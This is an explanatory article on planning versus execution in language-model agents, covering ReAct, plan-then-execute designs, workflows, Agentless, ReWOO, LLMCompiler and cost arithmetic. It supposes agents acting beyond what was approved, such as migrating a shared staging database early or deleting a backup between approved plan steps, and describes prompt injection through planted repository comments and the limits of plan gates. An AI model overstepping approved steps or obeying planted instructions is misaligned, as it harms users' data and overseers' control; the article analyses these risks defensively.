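# Separating planning from execution in language-model agents

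## What separating planning from execution means

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task through other software. It searches files, runs commands, edits code or queries a database, and continues until the task is complete or it reaches a limit. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are the most familiar kind. Separating planning from execution means the agent writes a plan covering several steps before it carries out any of them. Often a person or a program checks the plan before execution begins. Without this separation, the agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

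"Separating planning from execution" covers designs that differ greatly in what they can prevent. The plan can be a to-do list that a model writes for its own use or a script that no model can alter once it starts running, and much of what is true of the script isn't true of the list.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so it needs software around it to act on anything. Developers call this software the harness (or scaffold). It consists of the prompts, tools, permissions and memory, and the loop that connects them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md`.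 Code outside the model, usually the developer's own, then runs the command and passes the output back.

An agent loop repeats that exchange. It calls the model, runs the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model responds without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again. On the fourth, it tells the user, without calling a tool, that the tests now pass.

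At each turn, the model receives one long prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what this prompt contains in Codex. The first prompt starts with a system message, the tool definitions and the general instructions. These are followed by a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may reach), any instructions from the developer or the project, the working directory, and the user's request. After a tool call, the harness appends the model's reasoning, the call and the output. Nothing earlier changes, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Because the whole prompt is sent again each time, the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, although caching keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to linear.

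A plan in this conversation is therefore just more text among file contents and error messages, unless the harness treats it differently. It can also be lost, because when a session nears the model's maximum prompt length, called the context window, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so an instruction like "Ask me before touching the database" could be lost.

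### Two loops

The step-by-step design takes its name from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting. They start from an agent that, at time $t$, picks an action $a_t$ given its context $c_t$, the record of all observations and actions so far. They then enlarge the set of available actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action drawn from $L$ is a "thought". It leaves the environment unchanged and brings back no observation, and its only effect is to lengthen the context for the next step. An ordinary action, such as a search, does bring back an observation. In pseudocode, a ReAct loop with one thought per action looks like this:

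```
context = [instructions, tools, task]
loop:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if there is no action: return thought
    result = run(action)
    context += [thought, action, result]
```

A ReAct agent can still plan. Yao and colleagues' list of useful kinds of thought includes breaking a goal into parts, tracking progress and adjusting the plan when something goes wrong, and an agent may well write out five steps in its first thought. But the loop doesn't require a complete plan before the first action, and no line of the code above refers to a plan.

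*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to building plan-then-execute systems, calls the component that writes the plan the planner and the component that carries it out the executor. One model can fill both roles.

```
plan = planner(task)            # several steps, none carried out yet
check(plan)                     # optional: a person or a program
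done = []
while plan has steps left:
    step = remove first step of plan
    result = executor(step, done)
    done += [(step, result)]
    if result is not what the plan assumed:
        plan = planner(task, done, plan)    # replanning
return done
```

The `if` branch near the end is the replanning step, which revises the remaining steps after an unexpected result. Without it, the executor keeps following the plan even after the plan's assumptions have failed. Del Rosario and colleagues regard that rigidity as good for predictability and security, but as a defect when the original plan was wrong.

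The executor in this pseudocode could be, for example, a few lines of ordinary code, a small model that turns each step into a tool call, or a full ReAct loop that works on a single step until it is done. Many real systems take the last approach, which combines the two loops.

### A running example: renaming a column

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to rename the column `cust_id` in the table `orders` to `customer_id` throughout a repository, and then to migrate the staging database. Staging is the shared copy of a system on which a team tries out changes before customers get them. A reasonable plan has five steps:

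1. Search the repository for every use of `cust_id`, including tests and hand-written SQL.
2. Write a migration script that renames the column.
3. Update every reference that the search found.
4. Apply the migration to a throwaway local database and run the tests there.
5. Apply the migration to staging and check that the application still starts.

The first four steps affect only files under version control and a database that nobody needs, but step 5 changes something other people are using. Anyone who reads the list can spot this in a few seconds and might ask for a backup first.

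The list also doesn't specify which files to edit in step 3, because the search has not happened yet. A planner that reads the repository before writing the plan can specify them, and coding agents with a plan mode generally work that way.

Here is how the same task might begin in a ReAct loop:

| Turn | Tool call | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for `cust_id` | 41 matches in 17 files |
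| 2 | Read the code that defines `orders` | Contents of the file |
| 3 | Rename the column in that file | Edit saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | Six failures: the database has no column `customer_id` |

On turn 5, the model might plausibly respond to the error message by writing a migration and applying it either to a local database or to whichever database the project's settings point to. If the settings point to staging, the shared database will have the new column name while sixteen files still use the old one, and a colleague's application will stop working. The loop handles turn 5 exactly as it handled turn 1, so if changing a shared database calls for more caution than a text search, that caution has to come from the model or from a permission rule in the harness.

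### Three strengths of separation

How much would a plan have helped on turn 5? That depends on what, if anything, holds the agent to it.

In the weakest version, the plan is only text in the model's context. Codex has had a tool for this called `update_plan`, to which the model passes a list of steps, each marked pending, in progress or completed. In agcodex, a fork of Codex, the function that handles the call is in *plan_tool.rs*. It checks that the list is well formed, sends it to the user interface and returns "Plan updated". A comment above the function begins "This function doesn't do anything useful" and explains that the benefit is having the model record its plan where other software can show it. The function doesn't compare the next tool call with the list. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs that display their work, likewise treats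 a plan as something the agent reports and updates as it works.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "declared but unenforced". In its version, the model writes a plan, and an ordinary ReAct executor then receives it as extra context.

A text-only plan could still prevent some failures, mostly those caused by forgetting. An agent working through the seventeen files might forget step 4 and skip the tests, or finish the edits and never migrate anything. A list of unfinished steps in the prompt makes that less likely. The list may also survive when a long session is summarised. Daniel Vaughan's *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a blog post about the Codex tool, reports that the prompts Codex uses to condense a conversation refer to the plan. A user who is watching may also notice a misunderstanding and interrupt.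 But a text-only plan cannot block an action. If the model calls for the staging migration on turn 5, the harness runs it, regardless of the order of steps in the list.

In a stronger version, the harness withholds the tools that change things until someone approves the plan. OpenAI provides a read-only mode in Codex for planning. Anthropic documents a "plan" permission mode in which the model explores and proposes changes, and the harness never approves a file edit automatically. The model can still request an edit, but if the harness denies the request, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output.

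Such a gate could stop any error made before approval, and any error that a reviewer can recognise from the plan. For example, the agent may have thought the request included a `cust_id` column in a different table, or the developer may have meant a local copy when she wrote "staging". She can correct either misunderstanding before any files change.

However, the gate's effectiveness depends on how well the harness identifies changes. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool but not to tools that users attach through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside services), which have to enforce their own limits. A database tool might well be attached this way. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex does require approval for a destructive call to an attached tool if the tool is labeled as destructive. The protection therefore depends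 partly on the tool's developer labeling it accurately.

In the simplest implementation, the gate opens for every tool at once when the developer clicks "approve". The executor is then a ReAct loop with a plan in its context, as in the text-only arrangement, and its permissions are not limited to the five steps she approved.

In the strongest version, ordinary code runs the plan's steps in order. A model may fill in the details of a step, but it cannot add steps. Del Rosario and colleagues go further and give the executor only the tools that the current step needs. In their example, an agent that is adding up a cost has a calculator but no access to email, even though the next step is to send an email. For the column rename, the staging password would not be available before step 5, so the premature migration on turn 5 could not happen.

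Completing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted could also stop some prompt injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a file, web page or tool result. In a ReAct loop, every tool result feeds into the choice of the next action, so a planted comment such as "also upload the customer table to this address" could become a tool call. If the plan is already complete, the comment cannot add a step to it.

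*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to tool calls even when their sequence is fixed. In the column rename, the model writes the migration script in step 2, after reading the repository in step 1, so an injection in the repository could alter the script. Step 5 then runs whatever the script contains. If the script deletes the table, the program has still followed the approved plan. Fixing the steps therefore gives much less protection when one of them accepts arbitrary SQL or shell commands.

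Two features that make plans better also weaken this guarantee. A planner that reads the repository first can name the files to edit, but it also reads anything an attacker put there. A model that may replan after seeing results can add steps, unless something checks the revised plan as strictly as the original. Even without either feature, a program that faithfully runs a bad plan will produce a bad outcome. For example, if the developer named the wrong column and nobody noticed, step 5 will migrate that column.

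### Better results, or a chance to check

People want plans from agents for two reasons. One is to improve task success, since a model that works through the whole problem before acting may choose better steps and lose track of a long task less often. The other is to let someone review what the agent plans to do before it changes anything.

Vendors tend to claim that planning first both improves an agent's work and makes it easier to oversee. GitHub (2026), announcing a plan mode for its Copilot command-line tool, promises that users will catch misunderstandings before any code exists and "stay in control" of complex tasks. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends plan documents both for verifying an approach in advance and for steering the model through a long implementation. Del Rosario and colleagues likewise say that an upfront plan improves reasoning and leaves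 an auditable record of intent.

Either benefit can exist without the other. A plan might raise the success rate even if nobody reads it. A plan that doesn't raise the success rate, or even lowers it a little, might still be worth having if it lets a developer remove step 5 on the one day when staging holds data she can't replace. So a benchmark showing that planners solve more tasks is not evidence that plan approval prevents damage, and catching a damaging action at review doesn't show whether planning helps in general.

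Measures of plan adherence can also miss actions that were not in the plan. Oota and colleagues define plan adherence as whether the executed actions complete the declared steps, and separately check whether the steps happen in the declared order. The order check allows extra actions between steps, which is sensible for studying task performance because real work involves detours. But an agent that carried out all five steps of the column rename in order and deleted a backup between the third and fourth would pass, and the check would be inadequate for someone who approved the plan to prevent damage.

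The two purposes also call for different designs once work has begun. Suppose the search in step 1 missed a reporting script because the script builds its SQL at run time, and the tests in step 4 fail as a result. To finish the task, the agent should replan, adding a step to fix the script and perhaps another to rebuild some reporting tables, neither of which the developer approved. Sending every revision back to her ensures that her approval still covers what the agent does, but it causes an interruption each time the repository differs from what the planner assumed.

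## Fixed workflow or open-ended agent loop

A developer who already knows the steps of a task can write them into the program. The model then doesn't have to write or revise a plan, and nobody has to approve one during the run. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, draws its main distinction between workflows, where the developer's code decides which model and tool calls happen and in what order, and agents, where the model decides as it goes along.

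LangChain, which makes the LangGraph library for building both, defines workflows and agents in nearly the same way, and in a table in *LangGraph Execution Control* it rates workflows high in predictability and agents low. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) uses "workflow" more loosely, to mean any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, even one that an agent chooses.

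### Ways to fix the steps in code

The simplest pattern in Anthropic's guide is prompt chaining, in which each model call works on the output of the previous one and ordinary code can check the output between calls. A program might ask for an outline, check that it meets certain criteria, and only then ask for the document. The chain takes longer than a single call, but each call has an easier task. The column rename could also be a chain in which code runs the text search, a model edits one file at a time, and code runs the tests and stops if they fail.

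Routing sorts incoming requests, such as refund requests and technical questions, and sends each kind to its own prompt and tools. It depends on accurate sorting. Parallel calls either split a task into independent parts or run the same task several times and combine the answers. For example, a program can use several prompts to review the same code for vulnerabilities, and the developer decides how many of the reviews must find one before the program flags the code.

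In an evaluator loop, one model call writes something, another criticises it, and the first tries again. The developer still fixes the shape of the loop, including when it stops. In newer advice, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), the company recommends setting a maximum number of rounds and a quality threshold beforehand, because an evaluator can go on finding small faults long after the work has stopped improving. Where a linter or other deterministic tool can do the checking, Anthropic prefers that to a model. (The 2024 guide also counts an orchestrator with workers as a workflow, although there a model chooses the subtasks.)

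Anthropic has also changed its advice on where to start. In 2024 it told developers that a single model call, with retrieved documents and a few examples, was usually enough. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that needed more, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody could predict the number of steps. In March 2026 it suggested first trying the whole pipeline as one agent, with the steps written into its prompt, and splitting it into a workflow only if the agent proved unreliable. The advice probably changed because models improved. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that those assumptions become outdated.

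OpenAI's guide sets stricter criteria for when to build an agent. It lists three kinds of work that justify one: decisions that need judgement, such as approving refunds; rule sets too complicated to maintain; and tasks that depend on reading unstructured text, such as an insurance claim. For anything else, it says, a deterministic program may be enough.

A builder can combine fixed workflows and agent loops in one system. In LangGraph, as LangChain explains, a workflow step can be a plain function, a single model call or an entire agent. The builder can then decide which steps need a model to choose what happens next.

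### Agentless: repairing code without an agent

In 2024, much of the research on automatic software repair focused on agents. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the task required an agent. They built a fixed pipeline and tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues in Python projects. Given the text of an issue and the repository, the system must produce a patch that resolves the issue.

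Agentless works in three stages:

1. Localisation. The model reads the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A similarity search over the code suggests more files, and the program keeps the top three. The model then sees only the class and function headers in those files and picks the relevant ones. Finally it reads the full code of those parts and picks the places to edit. The program repeats this last choice to get four separate sets of locations.
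2. Repair. For each set, the model writes ten candidate patches as small search-and-replace edits, which makes forty in total.
3. Validation. The model writes up to forty tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't reproduce it, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then runs the project's existing tests on every patch, keeps the patches with the fewest failures, applies the new test, and submits whichever surviving patch turned up most often.

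The model never chooses the next stage, and it can't run arbitrary shell commands, which limits the damage it could do. But the validation stage executes tests that the model wrote, and those tests can contain any code, so this pipeline should still run in a sandbox.

Xia and colleagues ran Agentless with OpenAI's GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench. The table compares it with SWE-agent, a well-known agent loop of the time.

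| System | Model | Problems solved | Average cost | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.00% | $0.70 | 78,166 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.33% | $2.53 | 498,346 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.00% | $1.62 | 521,208 |

No other open-source system in the comparison did better than Agentless, but eight closed-source systems did, and the best of them scored 43%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by human annotators, Agentless solved 38.80% and SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 23.20%. An agent running a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 49.00%.

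Avoiding an agent loop accounts for less of this result than the table suggests. When Agentless chose among its forty patches by majority vote alone, it solved 77 of the 300 Lite problems. Adding the existing tests raised that to 81, and adding model-written tests raised it to 96. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that also used GPT-4o, solved 92. So without the model-written tests, Agentless would have solved fewer problems than at least one agent loop using the same model, and an agent loop could generate tests too.

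Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 problems, but only 94 of those tests accepted the developers' own fix. The tests still helped, partly because the program ran the existing tests first and ignored the new test if no patch could pass it.

The pipeline's main weakness was that it couldn't return to an earlier stage. The place that the developers had edited was still under consideration for 81.67% of the problems after files were chosen, 58.33% after classes and functions were chosen, and about half after exact locations were chosen. These figures are a rough guide, because a bug can sometimes be fixed somewhere else. If the model is given the wrong function at the repair stage, it can't ask for another file. Xia and colleagues reduced the loss by keeping the four sets of locations separate, which gave 96 fixes, compared with 88 from a single set. They also found that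 the closed-source agents did better than Agentless on issues whose text gave no clue to the location, and they attributed this to the agents' code search tools.

### Pipelines and minimal loops in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the developers of SWE-agent had a much smaller loop, mini-SWE-agent. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes its core as about 100 lines long. Its only tool is a shell, and it has no planner or fixed stages. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models on equal terms and call it "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

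The *mini-swe-agent* README reports over 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. As of September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20% in the same loop. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark because the scores have saturated.

Agentless's 38.80% and the loop's 97.00% don't establish that loops are better than pipelines, because the models are two years apart and these scores don't include Agentless running on a 2026 model. Xia and colleagues also listed leaked solutions as a threat to their own results, since the developers' patches are public and may be in a model's training data. That concern applies at least as much to later models. The new scores do show that a bare loop no longer holds a strong model back on problems like these.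 With 3% of the benchmark left, a pipeline could hardly beat the loop on accuracy, but it could still be cheaper or more predictable.

Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, makes a stronger claim, that coding is too hard for a functional coding agent to be built from pipelines. He reasons that an agent can fetch more information when it finds it needs it, whereas a pipeline must put everything the model will need into the prompt beforehand. The claim goes too far for small bug fixes, given Agentless's results with GPT-4o. But the shrinking localisation figures illustrate his reasoning well, and a bug fix with a clear description is the easy case. The column rename is harder because a text search misses the reporting script.

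Fixed pipelines are still used in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a version of Agentless with simpler localisation. The model produces one well-defined output at each stage, so training can reward the repair patch directly, without a long chain of actions in between.

Claude Code now also lets the model write the workflow, through a feature called dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduced it in early June, a week after the feature's release. The model writes a JavaScript program for the task, and a separate runtime executes it. In an interactive session, depending on the permission mode, the user can see the planned phases and read the script before agreeing to run it. Anthropic's documentation says that this "moves the plan into code". The script holds the loop, the branches and the intermediate results, and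 each unit of work goes to an agent with its own tools.

For the rename, such a script might start one agent for each of the seventeen files and another to run the tests. The script ensures that every file gets an agent, but not that each agent makes the right edit or runs only sensible commands, so the usual permission checks are still needed. A user who likes the result can save the model-written script and rerun it as an ordinary workflow.

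### How errors add up

Anthropic's 2024 guide lists "compounding errors" among the costs of letting an agent run by itself. A simple calculation shows why long tasks are hard. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step comes out right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently of one another, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

If a run has 20 steps and each succeeds independently 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, so about a third of runs fail. For 95% of runs to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

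Now add a check after every step that catches a fraction $c$ of the errors, and assume that the system corrects every error it catches:

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

If the checks catch half the errors, each step fails 1% of the time instead of 2%, and the chance that all twenty steps succeed is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Moving ten of the twenty steps into ordinary code that doesn't fail has almost the same effect, since $0.98^{10}$ is also about 0.82. This is a good argument for workflows, because steps that code can do reliably don't add to the chance of failure.

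The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, though, which is doubtful because mistakes often cluster. A model that misreads the request may get every step wrong in that run and none in the next. In the extreme case, where 2% of runs are wrong throughout and the rest are flawless, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and so does the whole task. Clustering also weakens the checks, because a second model call that misreads the request in the same way will approve the error.

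The formula also assumes that mistakes are never repaired, but an agent in a loop can repair them. When the agent in the column rename edits a file wrongly, the tests fail, the failure goes into the prompt and the agent can fix the edit on the next turn. Suppose later results expose 90% of the agent's mistakes and it repairs all of those. The rate of lasting errors then falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises to 96%. This is why Anthropic's guide says an agent must get "ground truth" from its environment at each step. A pipeline that cannot return to an earlier step, like the localisation stage of Agentless, loses this benefit unless the developer adds retries.

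Loops can also break the assumption in the other direction. Xia and colleagues argue that agents are bad at filtering out misleading information, so one wrong step gets amplified and affects every later decision. A false conclusion on turn 3 stays in the prompt on turn 4, so the success rate of each step depends on what came before and may fall as the run goes on.

Recovery also requires a mistake that the agent can see and undo. An agent can recover from a failing test on a throwaway database, but not from dropping a table from the only copy of some data. If one of the twenty steps is irreversible and goes wrong 2% of the time, no amount of recovery on the other nineteen will bring the success rate above 98%, and the mistakes that remain are the ones that do the most damage. A check is therefore worth more before that step than anywhere else. OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to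 rate each tool by whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake, and to pause for a check before using the risky ones.

### Signs of the wrong choice

A workflow that should have been an agent tends to collect exceptions. The developer of a column-rename workflow might add a branch for SQL that a program builds at run time, then another for reporting tables in a separate repository, then a third for a team that keeps its queries in spreadsheets. OpenAI's guide lists rule sets that have become hard to update as a reason to build an agent. It also says that frameworks which require the developer to define every branch in advance get cumbersome as a workflow becomes more dynamic. The guide recommends OpenAI's own code library, the Agents SDK, instead, so the comparison isn't neutral, but ordinary software has the same maintenance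 problem. Often the developer can hand just the troublesome step to an agent and leave the rest in code.

The opposite mistake is using an agent for a task that follows the same steps every time. Will Larson gives an example in *Building an internal agent*, on his blog Irrational Exuberance. Colleagues at his company posted code changes in a Slack channel for review, and he wanted to automatically mark those that no longer needed it. His prompt told the agent to fetch the last ten messages, extract the link from each, look up the change's status on GitHub, and add the mark if someone had merged or closed it. The agent usually did this correctly, but it sometimes marked an unmerged change, which then went unreviewed. None of the four steps required judgement. Larson's team added a setting that lets a Python script control the workflow instead, with model calls only where the script includes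 them.

He describes the same trouble with security alerts in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, also on Irrational Exuberance. An agent was supposed to tell the right team about critical vulnerabilities. It had become good at using ownership files and recent commits to work out who owned a piece of code, but it kept letting through lower-severity alerts, however firmly the prompt was worded against them. In the new version, code reads the severity field and filters the alerts, one agent finds the owners, and another writes the Slack message. Larson says that this works every time, though he presumably means the filter, since a model still has to guess the owner.

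Larson still starts with an agent to learn what a task involves, then moves control into code as the steps become clear. He gives a coding agent the old prompt and some logs, and usually has a working replacement within minutes. Before replacing a loop, a builder should read the runs in which the agent departed from its usual steps. A script will fix the problem if the agent made a mistake, as with the unmerged changes, but it will fail on those runs if the task was different that day.

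## How planner-executor systems are built

Larson could move his agents' work into scripts because the steps were the same every time. When the steps change from task to task, a developer can have a model write them and pass them to a separate executor. Researchers published most of these designs in 2023 and tested them with GPT-3.5 and similar models. The test scores are out of date, but developers still have to decide what the planner should output, how much the executor should see and when the plan may change.

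### From a prompt to a list of tasks

The simplest precursor of planner-executor systems has no separate executor. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop GPT-3 from skipping steps in maths problems, which it had done in 12 of 100 test examples. They replaced the usual prompt, "Let's think step by step", with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. The model writes the plan and the solution in one response and uses no tools, so no outside result can change the plan and nobody can check it before the solution follows.

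In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), the plan is structured data that a program can run. ChatGPT reads the user's request and outputs a list of tasks, each with a type, an ID number, the IDs of any tasks it depends on, and its inputs. In one example, task 0 detects the pose of a figure in a picture, and task 1 generates a new image from that pose and the text "a girl reading a book". Task 1 contains a placeholder for task 0's output, which doesn't exist yet when ChatGPT writes the list.

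The program then shortlists models for each task from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, by task type and number of downloads, and ChatGPT picks one. Each specialist model receives only its own inputs, and tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. At the end, ChatGPT writes a response from the results. The program doesn't return to planning during these stages, so if task 0 detects the wrong pose, task 1 draws it.

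### ReWOO: a plan with blanks

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to ordinary tools such as web search and calculators. Its planner writes every step before any tool runs and gives each result a name (`#E1`, `#E2` and so on) that later steps can use as an input. Workers then call the tools and fill in the results. A final model call, the solver, reads the plan with all its results and writes the answer.

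With some invented tools, the column rename might look like this:

```
Plan: Find every use of the old column name.
#E1 = Search[cust_id]
Plan: Write a script that renames the column.
#E2 = WriteMigration[orders, cust_id, customer_id]
Plan: Update every reference that the search found.
#E3 = EditFiles[#E1]
Plan: Migrate a throwaway database and run the tests.
#E4 = MigrateAndTest[local, #E2, #E3]
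Plan: Migrate staging and check that the application starts.
#E5 = MigrateAndCheck[staging, #E2]
```

The planner receives neither the 41 matches nor the test results, and the plan doesn't make step 5 conditional on step 4. The worker would therefore migrate staging even if tests failed, unless the developer had written the testing tool to halt the run on a failure.

Xu and colleagues tested tool failure by making every tool return "No evidence found." On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several lookups to answer, ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReWOO carried on to the solver, which could presumably answer some questions from the model's own knowledge. ReAct tended to try one broken tool after another until it reached its limit. Carrying on after a failure is useful when the worst outcome is a wrong answer, but not when the system is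 about to change a shared database.

The design also works poorly when the planner has no information about its environment. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding a vase in an unfamiliar room. A planner that can't look around has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet in advance, even if the vase is in the first one.

### LLMCompiler: a graph of tasks

A list runs one step at a time even when two steps have nothing to do with each other. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, had the planner write a graph instead. Each task names the earlier tasks whose results it needs, and ordinary code starts every task as soon as those results are ready. In this system, called LLMCompiler, the rename becomes:

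```
$1 = search("cust_id")
$2 = write_migration("orders", "cust_id", "customer_id")
$3 = edit_files($1)
$4 = migrate_and_test("local", $2, $3)
$5 = migrate_and_check("staging", $2, $4)

$1 search --> $3 edit files --+
                              +--> $4 local test --> $5 staging
$2 write migration -----------+
```

The search and the migration script can start together. The last task includes `$4` only to make it wait for the tests, since the staging migration doesn't use their output. If the planner left `$4` out, the program would start the staging migration as soon as the script was ready, possibly while task 3 was still editing files. In a list, the tests would run first even if the planner hadn't identified the dependency. Reviewers of a graph therefore have to check for missing dependencies as well as bad steps.

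The planner can't create a separate task for each of the seventeen files until the search has found them. LLMCompiler handles this by replanning, in which the results go back to the planner and it writes a new graph. Kim and colleagues tried this on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each graph covered one round of proposing and scoring partial solutions, and if none of them reached 24, the planner wrote another graph starting from the best candidates.

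### ADaPT and ReAcTree: planning when a task proves too hard

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order by running the executor before the planner. The executor attempts the whole task as a ReAct loop, and the planner runs only if the executor reports failure. The planner then splits the task into subtasks, typically three to five, and joins them with AND if all must succeed, or OR if one success is enough, as when the agent looks for a mug on the countertop and then in the cabinet. The executor attempts each subtask, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a fixed depth.

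With this design, the executor would start the rename before any plan existed. If it migrated staging on its first attempt and then reported failure, the planner would then divide up a task whose riskiest step had already happened. Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT on simulated households, a simulated shop and a crafting game, where a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A developer who wants to approve a plan in advance can't use this design unless the first attempt runs on a disposable copy.

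*ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a newer system tested on simulated household tasks, lets the agent decide when to divide its work. At each turn the agent can act, think, or create subgoals, each of which goes to a new agent with its own short context. It also chooses how to combine the subgoals. A "sequence" stops at the first failure, and a "fallback" stops at the first success. A "parallel" group runs every subgoal, one after another despite the name, and counts as a success if most of them succeed. That rule would be a mistake in the rename, because if nine of seventeen file edits succeeded, the group would report success with eight files still using the old name.

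### Plan-and-Act and a current template

All these planners were prompted general-purpose models, apart from a small planner that Xu and colleagues trained as a side experiment. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for using websites. Good plans to learn from were scarce, and a model that has never used a site tends to write plans that don't fit it. So they collected successful runs by a web agent and had another model infer a plan from the actions in each run. From these plans they generated 10,000 similar ones, then another 5,000 aimed at tasks the planner had been getting wrong.

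The executor turns each step into actions on the current page and discards old page content as it goes. The planner rewrites the remaining plan after every action, which lets the plan serve as memory. For example, once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can add the contributor's name to the step "follow the top contributor".

Framework developers now offer this arrangement ready-made. CloudWeGo's *Plan-Execute Agent* documents a version in Eino, a framework for the Go programming language. A planner writes a list of steps. An executor receives the list and the results so far, and works only on the first unfinished step, making at most 20 model calls by default. A replanner then either answers the user or replaces the list with a new one of the remaining steps, so approval of the original list covers only its first step.

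### Counting tokens

Xu and colleagues designed ReWOO mainly to save money. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so resending the whole prompt on every turn gets expensive. Suppose the initial prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more. The first call reads $P$ tokens, the second reads $P+d$, and the $n$th reads $P+(n-1)d$. The total is

$$T_{\text{ReAct}} = nP + \frac{dn(n-1)}{2}.$$

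In a ReWOO-style system, the planner reads the prompt once, and the solver reads a prompt of similar length plus all the results:

$$T_{\text{ReWOO}} \approx 2P + nd.$$

With $P = 2{,}000$, $d = 500$ and $n = 10$, the loop reads 42,500 tokens and the ReWOO-style system reads 9,000.

ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average across six benchmarks, but the savings varied a lot. On HotpotQA, ReAct used 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986. Much of the difference came from the six worked examples in the prompt. ReAct reprocessed them about five times, and its versions were longer because they included tool results. On StrategyQA, with one example and fewer steps, ReWOO saved only 24%.

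These calculations price every token equally, but with prompt caching the provider can charge less for the repeated part of each prompt. For illustration, if repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them is free, the 36,000 repeated tokens among the loop's 42,500 cost as much as 3,600 new ones. Adding the $P + 9d = 6{,}500$ new tokens brings the loop's cost to the equivalent of 10,100 full-price tokens. The ReWOO-style system gains little from caching, because its planner and solver start from different instructions, so its cost stays near 9,000. Under these assumptions, caching reduces the loop's cost from almost five times that of the ReWOO-style system to about 12% more.

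Replanning can use up the rest of the saving. A single replan after step 5 has to read the prompt and five results, which adds 4,500 tokens and brings the uncached total to 13,500. If the system replans after every step, as Eino's template does, the planning calls alone read

$$(n+1)P + \frac{dn(n+1)}{2} = 49{,}500$$

tokens, which is more than the ReAct loop read for the entire task. Caching would reduce this too, but the executor's own reading comes on top whenever the executor is a model.

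Dividing a task can still save tokens if each part gets a fresh context. Two five-step loops read 30,000 tokens in total, compared with 42,500 for one ten-step loop, because neither rereads the other's results. The planner's reading adds a little to the 30,000, and the saving depends on the second loop needing little from the first.

### Counting seconds

Caching doesn't remove the wait for model calls made one after another. Suppose a model call takes 2 seconds and a lookup takes 1. A loop that makes ten lookups and then answers takes 32 seconds. A planner might take 8 seconds to write out all ten lookups. If the lookups are independent, they can run together in 1 second, and the final answer takes 2 more, for a total of 11 seconds. If each lookup depends on the previous result, the lookups take 10 seconds and the total is 20.

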